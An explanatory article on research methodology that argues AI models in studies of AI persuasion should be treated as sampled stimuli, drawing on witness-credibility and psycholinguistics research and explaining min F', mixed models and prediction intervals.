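# Treating AI models as sampled stimuli in studies of AI's influence on people

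## From a few tested models to claims about AI in general

Experiments on AI influence measure how contact with an artificial intelligence system changes what people believe, feel or choose. Most recent ones use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can test only particular models, usually one or a few, but their question is normally about AI in general. Psychologists faced the same problem with the words, faces and speakers they used in experiments. Many now treat these materials as a sample from a larger set, as they have always treated participants. Applied to AI, this approach treats the tested models as a sample too, and includes in the result the uncertainty that comes from testing so few.

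The wording of a result can extend it from one tested model to AI in general. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with the 27 March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved the opinions of UK adults by 11.76 points on a scale from 0 to 100. "GPT-4o, March 2025 version, moved opinion by 11.8 points" reports that finding, but a reader of "AI moves opinion by 12 points" may apply the number to other companies' models, other instructions and other topics and, because of the present tense, to whatever systems are in use at the time. Even another version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored only 8.62 points in the same study. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, calls this problem "partly empirical and partly grammatical".

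### What a randomized experiment compares

The estimate of 11.76 percentage points (pp) comes from a design typical of the field. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online marketplace for survey-takers. Each participant rated three statements about one political issue from 0 to 100 and was then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group. The treatment group exchanged between two and ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a set position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again. The effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's. An average effect of 11.76 pp is compatible with some people moving thirty points and many not moving at all.

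Random assignment makes this comparison fair. Chance alone determines how age, party loyalty and stubbornness are distributed between the two groups, so only the treatment differs systematically. The groups in any one study will still differ a little by chance, and Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, warn against the common belief that randomization equalizes everything except the treatment. People who leave after assignment can also unbalance the groups. In the study that produced the GPT-4o figure, 3.21% of participants left before giving a final rating. Because drop-out seemed to differ somewhat between conditions, the researchers re-ran their analyses using these participants' first ratings as their final ones, and the main results held.

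Random assignment does not make the participants representative of anyone else. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023), in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, distinguish it from random sampling, in which every possible group of a given size from a population has the same chance of selection. A persuasion experiment recruits people who happen to have signed up to Prolific, just as a medical trial enrols patients who happen to arrive at the clinic. Applying the result to a wider population requires assuming that the treatment would have about the same effect there.

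All of this also applies to models, though researchers discuss it less. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people to models at random, so their comparison of one model with another is fair. But they chose the models themselves rather than drawing them at random from a larger set. Random assignment to four models gives good evidence about those four, but it doesn't show how a fifth would do.

### Fixed and random, crossed and nested

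A stimulus is anything a study presents to its participants, such as a conversation with a chatbot or a generated essay. Stimuli differ in factors such as their topic and the model that wrote them. A factor's levels are the values that the study tests.

A factor is fixed if the conclusion covers only the tested levels. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), an experiment in which two dated OpenAI models turned written theories into computer programs, treats its models this way. It describes them as "fixed comparison cases, not a random sample" and rules out any inference to their families, to other providers or to language models in general. A factor is random if the researcher treats the tested levels as drawn from a larger population and means the conclusion to cover that population. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes the same data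 both ways. Its main analysis treats the six tested models as fixed, and a second treats them as a sample from a broader population of models. The paper acknowledges that, with only six models, the second analysis gives a very imprecise estimate of how much models vary. The choice between fixed and random depends on what the researcher wants to conclude, not on any property of the models. Researchers disagree about whether hand-picked models can be treated as a sample.

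Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) includes a survey of 100 models that all answered the same 100 prompts, so models and prompts are crossed. One factor is nested within another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Conversations are nested within models, for example, because each conversation comes from a single model. A researcher can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt if Claude and GPT both work from the same eight prompts, but no statistical method can separate them if Claude gets one prompt and GPT gets another.

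The last two terms are confidence interval and prediction interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would produce a range containing the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. A confidence interval for the effect of GPT-4o alone reflects only chance variation in which people took part. A confidence interval for the average model is wider because it also includes chance variation in which models the researchers tested. A prediction interval for a new model is the range in which the effect of one further, untested model will probably fall. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) describes the equivalent range in medicine as the one in which the true effects of similar studies should lie.

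The prediction interval can be much wider than the confidence interval. Suppose ten models have an average effect of 9 pp, with a standard deviation between models of 1.5 pp, and so many people took part that sampling them adds negligible uncertainty. The confidence interval for the average model then runs from about 7.9 to 10.1 pp, and the prediction interval for an eleventh model from about 5.4 to 12.6 pp. With a hundred models, the confidence interval shrinks to between 8.7 and 9.3 pp, but the prediction interval still runs from 6 to 12 pp, because testing more models does not make them differ less. Both intervals apply only if the untested models are of the same kind as the tested ones. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* attaches this condition to its predictions, which hold for a new study "sufficiently similar" to those already in the analysis.

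### The layers at which a study samples

Researchers choose more than a model when they select an AI system for people to interact with. The persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues involve choices at six layers, and a study can test many options at one layer but few at another.

| Layer | What it is | What Hackenburg and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | A developer's line of related models | GPT, Grok, Llama and Qwen |
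| Dated version | One release within the line | Two versions of GPT-4o; mostly one version of each other model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that set the model's task | One task throughout, to argue for a set stance; in some conditions with details about the participant |
| Persuasion instruction | The strategy the model should follow | Eight, among them storytelling, moral reframing and giving facts |
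| Topic | The issue under discussion | 707 political issues |
| Generated text | The single reply or conversation | A new conversation each time, more than 91,000 in all |

The experiments cover a very wide range of topics and conversations, a fairly wide range of strategies, and a much narrower range of model families and versions. Breadth in one of these does not make up for narrowness in another. Researchers can learn a lot from seven hundred issues about whether an effect depends on the issue, but nothing about the models of a developer that was left out.

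The persuasion instruction can matter about as much as the choice of model. Averaged over the three studies, models moved opinion by 10.60 percentage points when told to pack in facts and evidence, and by 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. A study that used only the second instruction would have found a smaller effect for the same models.

The bottom layer, the individual generated text, is the easiest to overlook. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different text each time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a researcher who takes one text as typical of its prompt may attribute to the prompt what was due to chance. A study in which a thousand people read the same generated essay has this problem, because it samples only one of the essays the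 prompt could have produced. Live conversations avoid it, since each participant gets a new one.

Settings can also vary under the same model name, and none of these layers captures them. Iacono lists search, memory, tools, the amount of computation used for reasoning, and routing, where a provider sends some requests to a different model under the same product name. It is therefore more accurate to say that people in an experiment interact with a deployment, which is a dated version of a model with its prompt, settings, tools and interface.

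### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

General statements about AI influence tend to combine four claims. The most modest is that *this deployment caused the effect*. Random assignment of people and an exact record of the deployment are enough to support it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state the population, the kind of AI access, the effect size, the comparison and the period, and then say where more evidence would be needed. Stated this way, the GPT-4o result concerns UK adults on Prolific, political issues, conversations of about nine minutes, and ratings given immediately afterwards. Even this claim can fail if the provider makes an unannounced update to the model during data collection, because the measured effect then comes from a mixture of two deployments.

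One tested model is enough to prove that some AI can do something, provided the experiment was sound. The press release for the persuasion study, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025), makes this kind of claim in its headline, and the evidence fully supports it. One model's failure to persuade anyone would not disprove the claim, because another model might succeed, or the same model might succeed with a better prompt. For questions of misuse, this is often the claim that matters, since a campaign that wants to change minds will look for the strongest system. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what such a campaign might achieve. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt and tuning would persuade most, then applied it to conversations it had not been trained on, to avoid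 picking combinations that had done well by chance. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved opinion by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition.

Most readers will take a phrase such as "conversational AI sways political beliefs", which opens the same press release, to mean that AI does this on average. Testing one model cannot prove that, because data from one model contain no information on how much models differ. Raising the number of participants from a thousand to a hundred thousand narrows the interval around that model's effect, but not the interval around the average effect across models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this problem as mono-operation bias and gives the example of a researcher who tests only GPT-4 and draws conclusions about "AI assistance".

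Testing more models helps only once it is clear which population the average should describe. That population might be every model on the market, or the models people use most, weighted by use, and the two could give quite different answers. In the first of the three persuasion studies, ten of the thirteen models were open models that the researchers had tuned for conversation themselves. This was reasonable, because identical tuning let them isolate the effect of model size. But the public never used those ten versions, so an unweighted average over all thirteen models would not describe any population of interest.

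Leading models may be so alike on some outcomes that any of them can stand for the rest, but only a study of several models can show this. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four leading models from four companies argued with participants about the minimum wage. All four shifted opinion, by amounts ranging from 0.107 on the study's scale for Grok 4 to 0.167 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On this evidence, the direction of the effect looks fairly safe to generalize, but its size does not, because the largest shift was more than 50% larger than the smallest.

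The claim that *future AI will do it* requires the most support, because nobody can sample models that do not yet exist. A prediction interval for a new model is of limited use because it covers one more model like those tested, and next year's may differ in ways that matter. Researchers must instead find a trend and argue that it will continue. Hackenburg and colleagues, who extend their conclusions to "near-future AI", found that persuasion rose by 1.59 pp for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). That trend pools all their models, including the ones they tuned themselves. Among the models tuned by their developers, whose successors the public is most likely to encounter, the estimate was 0.32 pp (interval −1.18 to 1.85), so it is unclear whether larger models of that kind persuade more or less.

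## Child and adult witnesses: why one example cannot stand for a category

In the 1980s several psychologists asked whether jurors believe a child less than an adult who gives the same testimony. In a typical experiment, a child or an adult read a script on camera, and volunteers acting as mock jurors watched the recording and rated the witness's credibility. Because the words were the same, any difference in the ratings seemed to come from the witness's age. But the results conflicted. Some researchers found children less credible than adults, some found no difference, and others found children of six to eight more credible.

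Goodman, Golding and colleagues (1987), in *When a Child Takes the Stand*, showed 72 people a half-hour video of a trial over a fatal car accident. The eyewitness was 6, 10 or 30 years old, depending on the version, and the rest of the footage was identical. On a scale from 1 to 7, the jurors gave the 6-year-old 3.6 and the 30-year-old 5.0. Ross, Dunning and colleagues (1990), in *The Child in the Eyes of the Jury*, showed 114 students a trial for possession of cocaine in which the main prosecution witness was 8, 21 or 74. The 8-year-old did best, with a total of 55.4 across all the ratings, against 46.8 for the 21-year-old, although the researchers had expected jurors to discount the child.

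In both videos a single person represented each age. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that their child might have looked particularly "angelic" and that another boy might have made a worse impression. They had tried to choose equally attractive actors, and the jurors' ratings of attractiveness did not reliably differ, but they conceded that some other feature might have mattered. They wrote that the rigorous remedy was to film many versions with different people in each role, which would take more time, money and participants. They chose a simpler check and gave other students a written transcript. The child did best again, so the actor's looks cannot be the whole explanation. But Goodman and colleagues had also used written descriptions, of two other trials, and there the child did worst. The trial is a stimulus too, and each one is a single example of the many in which a child might testify.

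Unlike the other studies, Wells, Turtle and Luus (1989) used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults as witnesses. Seven jurors rated each witness, for 294 jurors in all. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) report that the study's witnesses differed far more within age groups than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. They attribute the variation to how confident the witnesses seemed and to qualities such as tone of voice, fluency and apparent sincerity.

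The spread probably overstates how much witnesses would differ in a scripted study. Each witness's score is an average over only seven jurors, so part of it depends on which seven rated that witness. If jurors' ratings of the same witness had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, chance alone would give averages of seven a standard deviation of about 0.6. The witnesses also seem to have had no common script, judging by the study's subtitle, "What happens when they use their own words?", so some may have had better things to say. Even so, the result could explain why the videos conflicted, since each compared one particular child with one particular adult.

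### A sample size of one

Wells and Windschitl conclude that an experiment with one stimulus per category has a functional sample size of one, however many people take part. A claim about children and adults needs a sample of both, although researchers usually count participants as the sample and treat differences among them as the source of chance error. The 1989 study had 14 witnesses of each age, and the error that matters is the variation among those 14. One child gives no information about that variation, just as one AI model gives no information about variation among models.

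This also affects how reviewers should combine studies. Wells and Windschitl imagine one experiment on gender and persuasion with 300 participants, one male speaker and one female speaker, and another with 150 participants and 15 speakers of each sex. The usual method of pooling results gives the first experiment twice the weight of the second, but they argue that the second deserves at least as much weight as the first.

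Psychologists had mostly treated the lack of stimulus sampling as a problem of generalization: the result might not hold for other witnesses. Wells and Windschitl argue that it is also a problem of confounding, which means that two possible causes vary together and the study cannot separate them. The child and the adult in a video differ in age, but also in voice, manner and other traits. Randomly assigning jurors to the videos doesn't remove these differences between the witnesses, because it only makes the groups of jurors comparable. The researcher also cannot randomly assign ages to the witnesses.

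The experiment shows that jurors believed this child less than this adult. Because of the confounding, it leaves open whether age had anything to do with the difference, so it does not support even the cautious claim that age lowered credibility "at least for these two witnesses".

### How often a single pair misleads

Suppose that children and adults are equally credible on average, and that a researcher picks two of each at random. If we rank the four witnesses by credibility, the two children can take six pairs of places, all equally likely. In one, both children rank above both adults, and in another, both rank below. The researcher therefore has a one-in-three chance of seeing a clear ordering by age even though the groups do not differ on average. With enough jurors, the ordering will also be statistically significant, and the researcher will make a Type I error (finding a difference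 that does not exist).

The same count gives a chance of 1 in 10 with three witnesses per age and 1 in 35 with four. With only one per age, one witness must come out ahead unless the two tie exactly, so a large enough pool of jurors will almost always produce a false difference. These figures understate the chance of a false difference when an analysis ignores the witnesses and compares only the average rating for each age, because with enough jurors the mixed orderings can also produce a significant difference.

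A study that uses a single pair can also miss a real difference between children and adults, which is a Type II error. Adults may be more credible on average, but the researcher might choose a convincing child and an unconvincing adult whom jurors believe equally. Recruiting more participants, the usual remedy for a missed effect, probably wouldn't help even with a thousand jurors per witness, because these two witnesses are equally credible.

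Wells and Windschitl coined the term "diametrical error" for a third possibility, in which a real difference exists but the study finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. They calculated how often this would happen if adults were more credible on average but the two groups overlapped by half. If 14 children have credibility scores from 1 to 14 and 14 adults have scores from 8 to 21, a researcher who draws one of each can draw 14 × 14 = 196 pairs. The child who scores 14 outscores six adults, the child who scores 13 outscores five, and so on down to the child who scores 9 and outscores one. The child is therefore more credible in 21 pairs, or 10.7%. If the groups overlap by 71%, with adults scoring from 5 to 18, the count rises to 45 pairs, or nearly 23%.

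In the first example, 168 of the 196 pairs still show a difference in the right direction, so using one pair is better than tossing a coin. But the researcher cannot know whether their pair is one of these, or how far the groups overlap, without data on other witnesses. Recruiting more jurors increases the risk of a significant result in the wrong direction. With few jurors, many of the 21 misleading pairs would produce no significant result. As the number of jurors grows, the statistical test can detect smaller differences between the two witnesses, and the risk rises towards the full 10.7% (21 of 196 pairs). When a study samples only participants, recruiting more of them makes such a result rarer.

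### Large effects and interactions

A large effect can still come from the quirks of one stimulus, although researchers sometimes argue otherwise. In the 1989 data, the age groups barely differed in credibility on average, but a researcher who happened to draw the most credible eight-year-old and the least credible adult would have found a very large effect in favour of children. Critics who never saw the child could not point to a quirk such as unusual poise, because a published article usually describes the witness only as "an eight-year-old".

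Another defence of using one example per category relies on an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Wells and Windschitl imagine an experiment in a shopping mall, where passers-by must walk around either a man, Stan, or a woman, Mary. Men leave more room for Stan than for Mary, while women leave the same room for both. Stan might have a look that other men take as a challenge and women ignore. The interaction would then come from Stan, and another man standing in the same place might not produce it. The defence overlooks this possibility when it assumes that any oddity of Stan's would affect men and women alike, and so attributes the pattern to gender.

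The argument works when the interaction counts against a specific rival explanation. For example, people who judge the personality behind a face recognize the face better later than people who judge its physical features. That result alone could mean that personality judgments take more effort. But extra effort should also improve verbal descriptions of the face, and those are better after people judge physical features. In the mall, the rival explanation could be anything that distinguishes Stan from other men, and no single pattern of results can exclude all of those differences.

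### Frank and Judy

Wells and Windschitl suspected that researchers overlook the problem partly because of how they write. Researchers write "the male" and "the female", and readers think about men and women in general. To test this, Wells and Windschitl e-mailed a description of a fictional study to psychology students and faculty at three large public universities, and received answers from 106 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 48 faculty members. In the fictional study, a researcher travels across the United States with two accomplices, a man and a woman, who ask 1,020 people for directions. The man gets directions from 88% of the people he approaches, and the woman from 57%. The researcher concludes that the gender of the person asking affects whether people help.

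Some respondents read about "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice". Others read the same text with the names Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. All rated how valid the conclusion was and listed any flaws they found.

| Respondents | Saw the flaw when the text said "male" and "female" | Saw the flaw when the text said "Frank" and "Judy" |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | None | 8% |
| Graduate students | Fewer than 10% | 46% |
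| Faculty | 8% | 63% |

The names also lowered the validity ratings that graduate students and faculty gave, but made no significant difference among undergraduates. Training in psychology seems to help people recognize the flaw when the wording exposes it, but to help very little otherwise. The percentages for faculty are rough, since only 48 took part, about 24 for each version, but a jump from 8% to 63% is unlikely to be due to chance.

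Respondents who spotted the flaw and named a number almost always wanted just one or two more people of each sex. Wells and Windschitl connect this to the "law of small numbers", a term from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman for the belief that even a small sample closely resembles its population. Many psychologists find two stimuli per category reasonable despite the one-in-three chance of a false ordering, though few would accept two participants per condition.

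The same rewording works for claims about AI. Suppose a researcher compares one essay by GPT-4o with one by a person called Judy and concludes that "AI is more persuasive than humans". Rewording this as "GPT-4o's essay was more persuasive than Judy's" makes it obvious that the conclusion goes beyond the data. Wells and Windschitl warn against choosing a stimulus because it seems typical, so GPT-4o's familiarity is not a good reason to choose it. The Rolling Stones and Beethoven come to mind easily as examples of rock and classical music, but neither is likely to be average. The analogy fits less closely when a researcher randomly assigns people to talk to GPT-4o or to have no such conversation, because then only the generalization from GPT-4o to AI lacks support.

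### Stimuli held constant, and the risky shift

Wells and Windschitl limit their charge of confounding to experiments in which the stimulus differs between conditions. If everyone sees the same face, and half judge it in relation to themselves and half in relation to someone else, the peculiarities of the face cannot explain a difference between the groups. Similarly, both groups in their own e-mail experiment read the same fictional study, so its details do not explain why the names mattered. But one example cannot show whether this result generalizes, with names mattering as much in descriptions of other flawed studies.

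Wells and Windschitl don't always insist on large samples of stimuli. One stimulus may be enough if a researcher can vary only the feature being studied, for example by matching two film scenes on everything relevant except violence, or by stating a witness's age in a transcript instead of showing a person. One may also be enough if the members of a category hardly differ. Where members plausibly do differ, Wells and Windschitl ask for evidence or argument that the chosen one is near the middle of its category. They admit that finding the middle may take as much work as testing a sample, and that no formula gives the right number of stimuli.

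Research on the "risky shift" shows that generalization can go wrong even when every condition uses the same stimuli. In 1961 James Stoner found that groups made riskier decisions than their members had made alone. Wallach, Kogan and Bem obtained the same result with different participants in 1962, and explaining it became one of the most intensively researched problems in social psychology that decade, according to the teaching handout *The Risky Shift*. Almost all of this research used the same questionnaire of twelve dilemmas. In one, a football captain can choose a safe play that will tie the game or a risky one that will win or lose it. Respondents give the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risk.

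In *Pessimism-Optimism and Risk Taking in Individual and Group Contexts*, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Kogan gave ten of the dilemmas to German students. Those who discussed them in groups of four lowered the chance of success they required from about 51% to 40%, while students who reconsidered them alone stayed near 50%. Other researchers had found similar shifts in the United States, France, Israel and New Zealand. The participants varied across this research, but the dilemmas' creators had always made the risky option the more desirable one. When researchers altered dilemmas or wrote new ones to give the risky option moral or other drawbacks, groups shifted towards caution.

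The effect also appeared outside the questionnaire. Lamm and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of French students shifted towards risk when betting. But Belovicz and Finch (1971), in *A Critical Analysis of the "Risky Shift" Phenomenon*, found no significant shift once they revised the answer scale and used different statistical tests. They suggested that the finding might apply only to people answering this questionnaire, though changing the scale and the tests provides little evidence about the dilemmas themselves. Psychologists now more often speak of group polarization, in which discussion makes a group's decisions more extreme in either direction.

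In *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) use the risky shift to argue that researchers repeating an experiment should use new stimuli as well as new participants, or at least add new stimuli to the old ones. The twelve dilemmas in the risky-shift questionnaire were a larger sample than one child, but all twelve shared a feature that favoured risk. Researchers who translated the questionnaire for use in another country tested whether the effect held for other people, but they kept the same biased dilemmas.

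## Words and faces: the statistics of sampling both people and stimuli

Studies that translated the risky-shift questionnaire tested new people on old materials, and psycholinguists, who study how people process language, long did the same with words. Suppose an experiment compares how quickly people recognize nouns and verbs, using 20 of each. The usual analysis would average each person's times over the 20 nouns and over the 20 verbs, then test whether the difference between the two averages was consistent from person to person. But averaging removes the differences between words, so the test treats these 40 words as if they were the only nouns and verbs in the language.

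E. B. Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it widely known in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) explains that the words in an experiment have to be a sample because a language has too many words and sentences to test them all. *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* (Chang and Lane, 2016) reports Clark's finding that if an analysis ignores the variation among words, the chance of a false positive approaches 100% as the number of people grows. Adding people has the same effect here as adding jurors does in the example with one child and one adult.

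### F1, F2 and min F′

Clark's solution starts from two separate tests that both use the F statistic, which here is the squared difference between two conditions divided by its squared standard error. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The first test, F1, averages over the stimuli and takes its standard error from the variation among people, while the second, F2, averages over the people and takes its standard error from the variation among stimuli.

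Chang and Lane illustrate the two tests with invented ratings of ice cream and cake. Three people each rate three flavours of ice cream, and three other people each rate three flavours of cake. They give two versions of the data, between which each person's average rating stays the same but the flavours' averages change.

| Version | Ice-cream flavours | Cake flavours | F1 | F2 | min F′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
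| Flavours alike | 6.33, 6.33, 6.00 | 4.00, 4.00, 4.33 | 12.45 | 180.50 | 11.65 |
| Flavours differ | 8.00, 5.33, 5.33 | 2.00, 2.33, 8.00 | 12.45 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Ice cream leads by 2.11 points in both versions, and F1 gives the same significant result in both (p = 0.024) because it uses only each person's average. But in the second version, one cake flavour scores as high as the best ice cream, and a different choice of three cakes might have reversed the result.

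The last column combines the two tests. Hutchinson, Wei and Louwerse, in *Avoiding the language-as-a-fixed-effect fallacy*, give Clark's formula:

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

The formula for min F′ adds the uncertainty due to people to the uncertainty due to stimuli. If D is the difference between conditions, F1 is D² divided by the squared standard error due to people, and F2 is D² divided by the squared standard error due to stimuli. Substituting these into the formula gives D² divided by the sum of the two squared standard errors. In the second version of the data, D² is 4.46 and the squared standard errors are 0.36 for people and 4.58 for flavours, so min F′ is 4.46 / 4.94 = 0.90.

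Psychologists often preferred the simpler rule of accepting a result if F1 and F2 were both significant. This rule is too lenient because each test leaves out the uncertainty that the other includes, so passing both doesn't account for both sources of uncertainty at once. With many people and many words, an F of about 4 is significant at the 5% level. If F1 and F2 are both 6, the result passes under this rule, but min F′ is only 3, which is not significant.

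In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) measured the error rates by simulating experiments in which the conditions did not differ. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which would turn 5% into at least 50%. Even when both had to be significant, the rate could exceed the intended level. Min F′, by contrast, was very conservative when the words varied little or the treatment affected everyone about equally, because noise in individual responses enters both standard errors and min F′ therefore counts it twice. The double counting matters little if words and people vary a lot, but otherwise the noise makes up most of the total.

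Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) write in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that the *Journal of Memory and Language* once made reporting min F′ a standard for publication, but never required it to be significant. This practice became less common. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a count showing that, of the 220 articles in that journal from 1993 to 1997 that mentioned F1 and F2, 120 reported only those two. They think some researchers did not understand that F1 and F2 were steps in calculating min F′, while others disliked losing a significant result.

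### The mixed model

Most methodologists now recommend replacing these F tests with a mixed-effects model, or mixed model, which is a statistical equation, not an AI model. It is called mixed because it has both fixed effects, such as the average difference between two conditions, and random effects, which describe how people and stimuli differ from the average. On the ice-cream data, Chang and Lane obtained an F of 12.45 for the first version and 0.94 for the second, so only the first supports a conclusion about ice cream and cake in general.

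Baayen and colleagues illustrate the equation with an invented experiment in which three people respond to three words. Each word follows another word after a long or a short delay. The average response takes 522.2 milliseconds after a long delay and 19 milliseconds less after a short one. The first person is generally 26.2 milliseconds faster than average, but the short delay speeds them up by 11 milliseconds less than it does the average person. Responses to the first word are 28.3 milliseconds faster than average. The predicted time for this person and word after a short delay is therefore 522.2 − 19 − 26.2 + 11 − 28.3 = 459.7 milliseconds. The recorded time is 475 milliseconds, and the difference of about 15 milliseconds is counted as noise.

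An adjustment to the general level, such as the 26.2 milliseconds, is a random intercept. An adjustment to the effect of the condition, such as the 11 milliseconds, is a random slope. The analysis is mainly meant to estimate how much intercepts and slopes vary across people and words, because that variation shows how far a new person or word might depart from the average.

Social psychologists have the same problem with faces. Almost forty years after Clark's paper, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) found that researchers who showed people photographs of particular Black and white individuals seldom allowed for the choice of photographs. The same three psychologists, Judd, Westfall and Kenny, later extended the method to many more designs in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017). That review cites a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness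 of 60 faces. Differences between faces accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between raters for 15%. Another 33% came from particular people liking particular faces, and the rest was error.

Judd and colleagues use "target" for whatever participants respond to, and an AI model can be a target as well as a face can. Suppose several AI models each argue for a policy in two ways, with facts or with stories, and people rate their support for the policy afterwards. Let c be +1 for facts and −1 for stories. In slightly simplified notation, the full equation for one rating is:

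rating = β₀ + β₁c + (p₀ + p₁c) + (t₀ + t₁c) + (u₀ + u₁c) + e

The fixed effects are β₀, the overall average, and β₁, half the average difference between facts and stories. The letters p, t and u stand for the person, the target and the pair they form. A subscript 0 marks an intercept and a subscript 1 a slope. Each person, target and pair term has its own variance.

| Term | Variance | What it means when the target is an AI model |
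|---|---|---|
| p₀ | σ²(P) | Some people support the policy more than others, whichever AI model they talk to |
| p₁ | σ²(P×C) | Facts, compared with stories, work better on some people than on others |
| t₀ | σ²(T) | Some AI models win more support than others, whether they use facts or stories |
| t₁ | σ²(T×C) | The advantage of facts over stories is larger for some AI models than for others |
| u₀ | σ²(P×T) | Particular people respond especially well or badly to particular AI models |
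| u₁ | σ²(P×T×C) | The advantage of facts depends on the pairing of person and AI model |
| e | σ²(E) | Everything else, including chance differences between conversations |

For a claim about AI in general, the important variance is σ²(T×C), the variance of t₁ across AI models. The advantage of facts for one model is 2β₁ + 2t₁, because c changes by 2 between the conditions. The standard deviation of this advantage across models, τ, is therefore twice the standard deviation of t₁, so τ² = 4σ²(T×C).

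The usual software is lme4, a free package for the statistics program R. With the variables renamed for this example, the line that fits the full equation is:

`lmer(rating ~ c + (c | person) + (c | model) + (c | person:model), data = d)`

The part before the first bracket gives the fixed effects. Each bracket adds a random intercept and a random slope for the variable to the right of its bar. Estimating every variance separately requires each person to talk to each AI model several times in each condition, which is rarely practical. In simpler designs, some of the variances cannot be estimated separately, so the researcher leaves out the terms that the data cannot distinguish from others.

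Leaving out a slope that the data could support is a serious error. Barr and colleagues simulated experiments in which the effect varied among people or words that appeared in both conditions. Analyses with only random intercepts always generalized worse than separate F1 and F2 tests, and often worse than F1 alone. Including unnecessary slopes reduced statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) only slightly. Reporting "random effects for models" is therefore not enough, since that could mean intercepts only.

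*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* treats its six tested models as a sample in its second analysis. The analysis uses the term `(1 | model)`, which gives each model its own intercept but not its own slope. This allows some models to make more errors than others, but assumes that a change in conversation memory affects all of them equally. The estimated effect of memory is −1.80 in log odds, with a standard error of 0.16. That standard error leaves out any variation among models in the effect of memory, so it is probably too small for a claim about models in general.

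### When each person talks to one AI model

In most studies of AI influence, each person talks to only one AI model, so people are nested within models. Judd and colleagues give formulas for two versions of this design. To compare facts with stories, for example, a researcher could assign ten AI models to argue using facts and ten others to argue using stories. Alternatively, each of the twenty could use facts with half of the people it talks to and stories with the other half.

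Let N be the total number of people, q the total number of AI models, and σ the standard deviation of ratings among people who talk to the same model in the same condition. If the groups are of equal size, the squared standard error of the difference between conditions is:

- different models in each condition: SE² = 4σ²/N + 4[σ²(T) + σ²(T×C)]/q
- the same models in both conditions: SE² = 4σ²/N + 4σ²(T×C)/q

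The second formula lacks σ²(T), the variance in how persuasive AI models are overall. When the same models appear in both conditions, an unusually persuasive model raises the ratings in both by the same amount, which cancels when one condition is subtracted from the other. In the first design, the models differ between conditions, so an unusually persuasive model raises the average of only one condition. In lme4, the random-effects term for models is `(1 | model)` for the first design and `(c | model)` for the second.

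As an invented example, suppose σ is 25 points, the standard deviation of t₀ is 3 and that of t₁ is 1. If 4,000 people talk to 20 AI models, the standard error is 1.62 points when each model appears in one condition and 0.91 when each appears in both. With the same number of people, a design with each model in one condition would need 200 models to reach 0.91.

Some researchers even assume that stimuli don't need to be counted as a sample if both conditions use the same ones. Chang and Lane call this a common error, and show why with another set of invented ratings, in which the same three flavours come as both ice cream and cake. The ratings come in two versions, and F1 is 64 in both. In the first version, people prefer the ice cream for every flavour, by 1.67 to 3.33 points. In the second, the preference ranges from 6.33 points for the ice cream to 1.33 points for the cake. In the mixed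 model, the preference is significant in the first version (p = 0.019) but not in the second (p = 0.180), where another three flavours could have given a very different average.

### AI against a control group without AI

Many experiments compare people who talk to an AI model with people who talk to none. These do not fit either formula, because the control group has no target, but the same reasoning applies. Let n be the number of people in each group, or arm, and m the number of AI models, with the people in the AI arm divided equally among them. If σ is the same in both arms, then:

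SE² = 2σ²/n + τ²/m

The first term is the uncertainty from sampling people, and the second is the uncertainty from sampling AI models. An analysis that ignores the sampling of models leaves out the second term. The table assumes that σ is 25 points and τ is 3 points. Its last column shows how often an analysis without the second term would find a significant effect at the 5% level if some models raised ratings and others lowered them, but AI had no effect on average.

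| AI models | People per arm | SE counting people only | SE counting people and models | False positives if the analysis counts people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.79 | 2.26 | 49% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.16 | 2.13 | 88% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.79 | 1.04 | 14% |
| 20 | 50,000 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 65% |

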